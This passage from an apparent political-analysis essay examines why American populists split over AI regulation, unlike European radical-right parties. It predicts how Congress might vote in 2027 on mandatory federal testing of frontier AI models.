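Part of the difference may arise because the study covers parliamentary speeches. The United States was among the countries where speeches leaned most strongly towards opportunity, which fits The American Conservative's view that most elected Republicans side with the optimists. Bannon is a podcaster, so the study would not include him. Other countries may also have sceptics on the radical right who neither control a party nor sit in parliament.

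But there are also reasons to expect a real difference. Because the leading AI companies are American, a nationalist in France or Italy can present AI as a way to depend less on foreigners, while an American populist sees companies run by the same domestic elite that he already blames for suppressing conservative speech. Falling behind is also a less urgent worry in the country that leads, although Trump still makes that argument about China.

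The party system probably matters as well. In many European countries populists have their own party, whose leaders can set a single position. American populists share a party with business conservatives and technology investors, so they argue with these groups within the party and in public. Primaries and podcasts give dissenters an audience that party leaders do not control.

Finally, the moratorium involved more than AI, so conservatives could oppose it to defend the states, children or Christian ideas of human dignity without taking a position on workplace regulation. Chueri and Törnberg think workplace regulation fits poorly with the radical right's usual themes. Some of the American exception may therefore disappear when Congress votes on AI and jobs.

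### What each view predicts for 2027

From January 2027, Democrats will control both houses of Congress while Trump remains president. A vote on a bill requiring federal tests of frontier models would help distinguish between the explanations, especially if Congress also voted on other AI bills.

| View | Vote on mandatory federal tests | Later AI votes |
|---|---|---|
| One left–right line | Nearly all Democrats for and most Republicans against; moderates cross over | The same pattern on most bills |
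| A second line based on trust in technology firms | Populist Republicans for; business-friendly Democrats against | The same people cross over each time |
| Several ideologies | Hawley for, Paul against | Different people cross over, depending on whether a bill concerns states, children or markets |
| A temporary mixture | Some members of both parties cross over for no clear reason | The gap between the parties grows |

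Hashim expected the new majority to pass a bill with mandatory testing early in the year. On his early count, Democrats might hold 56 Senate seats, so they would need four Republicans to end debate. Before the moratorium collapsed, Hawley, Paul, Lisa Murkowski, Ron Johnson and Jerry Moran all seemed likely to vote against it, and none of them faces voters again before 2028. If the dividing line is trust in technology firms, Democrats could seek their four votes from this group. If the opposition came from several ideologies, they could not count on Paul, who wants less federal power.

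Overriding a veto would take 67 senators, including 11 Republicans, so it would need support from well beyond the populists. There are some signs that this is possible. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that Brett Guthrie, whose House committee produced the moratorium, said in October 2026 that he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". Neither party yet owns the issue of rogue models, so Jacobson and colleagues' theory would predict more Republican votes for a bill about them than for one about racial bias or corporate power.

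The effect of being in government is harder to predict because each party will control part of it. Republicans in Congress will be less responsible for the economy and may criticise AI more freely, but doing so would still mean attacking their own president's record. Democrats will control Congress but not the agencies that promote AI, so they may continue to talk like an opposition party.

The date of each vote will matter too. Leicht argues in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* that the best time to pass an AI law is between the midterms and the next primaries. Once 2028 candidates start competing for their own party's voters, they will have more reason to oppose whatever the other party supports. If the mixture is temporary, a testing bill should therefore win more Republican votes in spring 2027 than it would a year later.
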